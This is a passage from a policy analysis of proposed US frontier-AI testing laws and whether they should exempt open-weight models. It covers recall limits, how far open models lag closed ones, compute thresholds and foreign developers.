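Supporters of open models argue that publishing parameters helps research and competition. Outside researchers can examine how an open model works and retrain it, which a company selling access may not allow. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, argues that such models let developers build systems that are "safe, secure, and fit for purpose". Stability AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in light rules, but small companies do benefit from not having to pay $278 million to train their own.

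*Making SB 1047 Illegal* calls laws like SB 1047 "de-facto bans on open research and publishing" and presents a draft federal bill, written with Dean Ball and another co-author, to stop states from enacting them. Another draft statute by Ball includes a finding that state and local rules on releasing models impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". Both drafts target state laws, and the second would replace them with a national framework for developers. It therefore gives reasons to keep rules on release light and uniform, but does not show that a federal testing bill should exempt open-weight models.

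Requiring developers to test a model before release is very different from banning it. A company that can afford to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations can usually afford to test it, and researchers and start-ups can still download the model after release. A law becomes a ban in practice when it requires something the developer of an open model cannot do, such as preventing every unsafe modification or switching off every copy.

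The third argument for an exemption is that an open-weight model has no central operator. Once people are running their own copies, nobody can watch all the users, block the dangerous ones or correct a fault everywhere, so Congress would achieve nothing by requiring the original developer to do so. This is a strong argument against duties that continue after release, but it does not apply to tests before release, when the developer still has the only copy, and it makes those tests more important.

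The case against exempting open-weight models is that a company can't recall parameters once it has published them. A company that discovers its chatbot can help someone make a pathogen can quickly withdraw it, but if the parameters are public, the company can only ask people to delete them. An exemption would also reward the less reversible choice. If two companies trained identical models, and one sold access while the other published the parameters, only the company selling access would have to test its model.

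*Thoughts on SB 1047* accepts that the California bill would in effect have banned open release of models with hazardous capabilities, and considers this a reasonable trade-off if the tests set an appropriate bar for "hazardous". A bar low enough to include every model that could explain textbook chemistry would greatly hinder research and improve safety little. The paper also calls for a clearer definition of derivative models, the modified versions for which the original developer might be responsible.

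Tests of an open-weight model should also examine it without its safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can try to remove them. If a bill required testing only the released version, a model could pass and then become dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning.

Supporters of open release can reply that a model should be judged by the risk it adds. If people can already download five models with the same ability, stopping a sixth protects almost nobody. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a cautious position in its 2024 report on open models. Fenwick describes the federal approach as collecting evidence about future models, whereas California wanted to regulate the next generation. The argument about added risk is persuasive for a model that merely equals existing ones, but it does not apply to the first open-weight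 model with a new dangerous ability. A developer may need to test a model to learn whether it is the first.

California's SB 53 later applied the same transparency and incident-reporting rules to large developers whether or not they publish their models' parameters, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. A large open-source developer must publish and follow a safety policy, which it can do even though it cannot control every later modification of its model.

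### How far open models are behind

Open-weight models appear to be only months behind the best closed ones, so an exemption would matter more than if they were many years behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

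This kind of lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it. The two estimates cover different things, so their agreement is only rough support. Two models are a small sample, and results on hacking may not carry over to biology. The measured lag can be too short if open developers tune their models to public tests. It can also understate how far open models trail the most advanced systems if companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

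Even so, a lag of several months is short compared with the time legislation takes. If the lag were four months, open-weight models would match the best closed models available at enactment more than a year before the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay ended.

Because of the lag, testing closed models can also help hospitals and power companies estimate how long they have to strengthen their defences, a purpose that has little to do with controlling the models. If the lag is four to seven months, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, an open-weight model would have similar hacking skills between January and April 2027.

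A lag in months does not measure how much compute an open model needed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations after four months and 7 × 10^25 after seven. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover the model trained after four months but not the equally capable one trained after seven. A developer that distilled its model from the closed model's outputs might need much less compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, so it would be outside S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act whether or not they exempted open-weight models.

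An express exemption for open-weight models would therefore affect only those above the compute threshold. Models below it already fall outside the testing requirement, and Congress would have to lower the threshold or add a capability test to cover them.

### Models developed abroad

Both bills probably cover a foreign developer that publishes a model's parameters for Americans to download, because both refer to "interstate or foreign commerce". S. 5616 would cover a foreign model above its threshold once it was "accessible to users in the United States". Any of these rules would be hard to enforce abroad, because a laboratory with no American offices, customers or bank accounts could ignore a fine of $1 million a day.

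The FRONTIER Act's size test also has a gap. It counts AI spending only if a developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory that spent $2 billion on Chinese staff and data centres could argue that none of that spending counted, and so stay in the base tier. An American rival with the same budget would reach the spending threshold for the large tier.

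Regulating the American companies that use foreign models would be easier. Under S. 2938, a company that downloaded a foreign model trained with more than 10^26 operations and sold access to it might be covered as its owner. A website that only hosted the model's files for download would have a better argument that it was not a developer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that runs an unmodified foreign model is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model. The Act's emergency orders do not fill this gap. An order against the foreign laboratory would apply to versions that others made by fine-tuning or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order would bind only the laboratory, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act "in concert or participation" with it. An American start-up that downloaded the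 model independently would probably not be acting in concert with anyone, so the order could apply to the start-up's model without binding the start-up.

Another clause could make this worse by making emergency orders the only way the federal government can restrict a frontier developer's deployment of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used import rules to stop American companies from hosting the foreign model because of such a risk, the laboratory could argue that they were unlawfully restricting its deployment.

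Congress could require a test from any American company that earns more than a set amount from a foreign open-weight model. To avoid repeat tests, the law could let companies using the same model share one result, as long as nobody had changed the model substantially. The requirement would not cover people who ran the model on their own machines. It would also give companies some reason to prefer American models that their developers had already tested.

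The government could also test an open model itself, without the developer's cooperation that it would need for a closed one. It can download the model, remove the safeguards and measure what it can do. For a foreign model, officials would usually have to do this after release. They could then warn companies about their findings, or stop American firms from hosting the model if Congress had given them that power, but they could not take back copies already downloaded.
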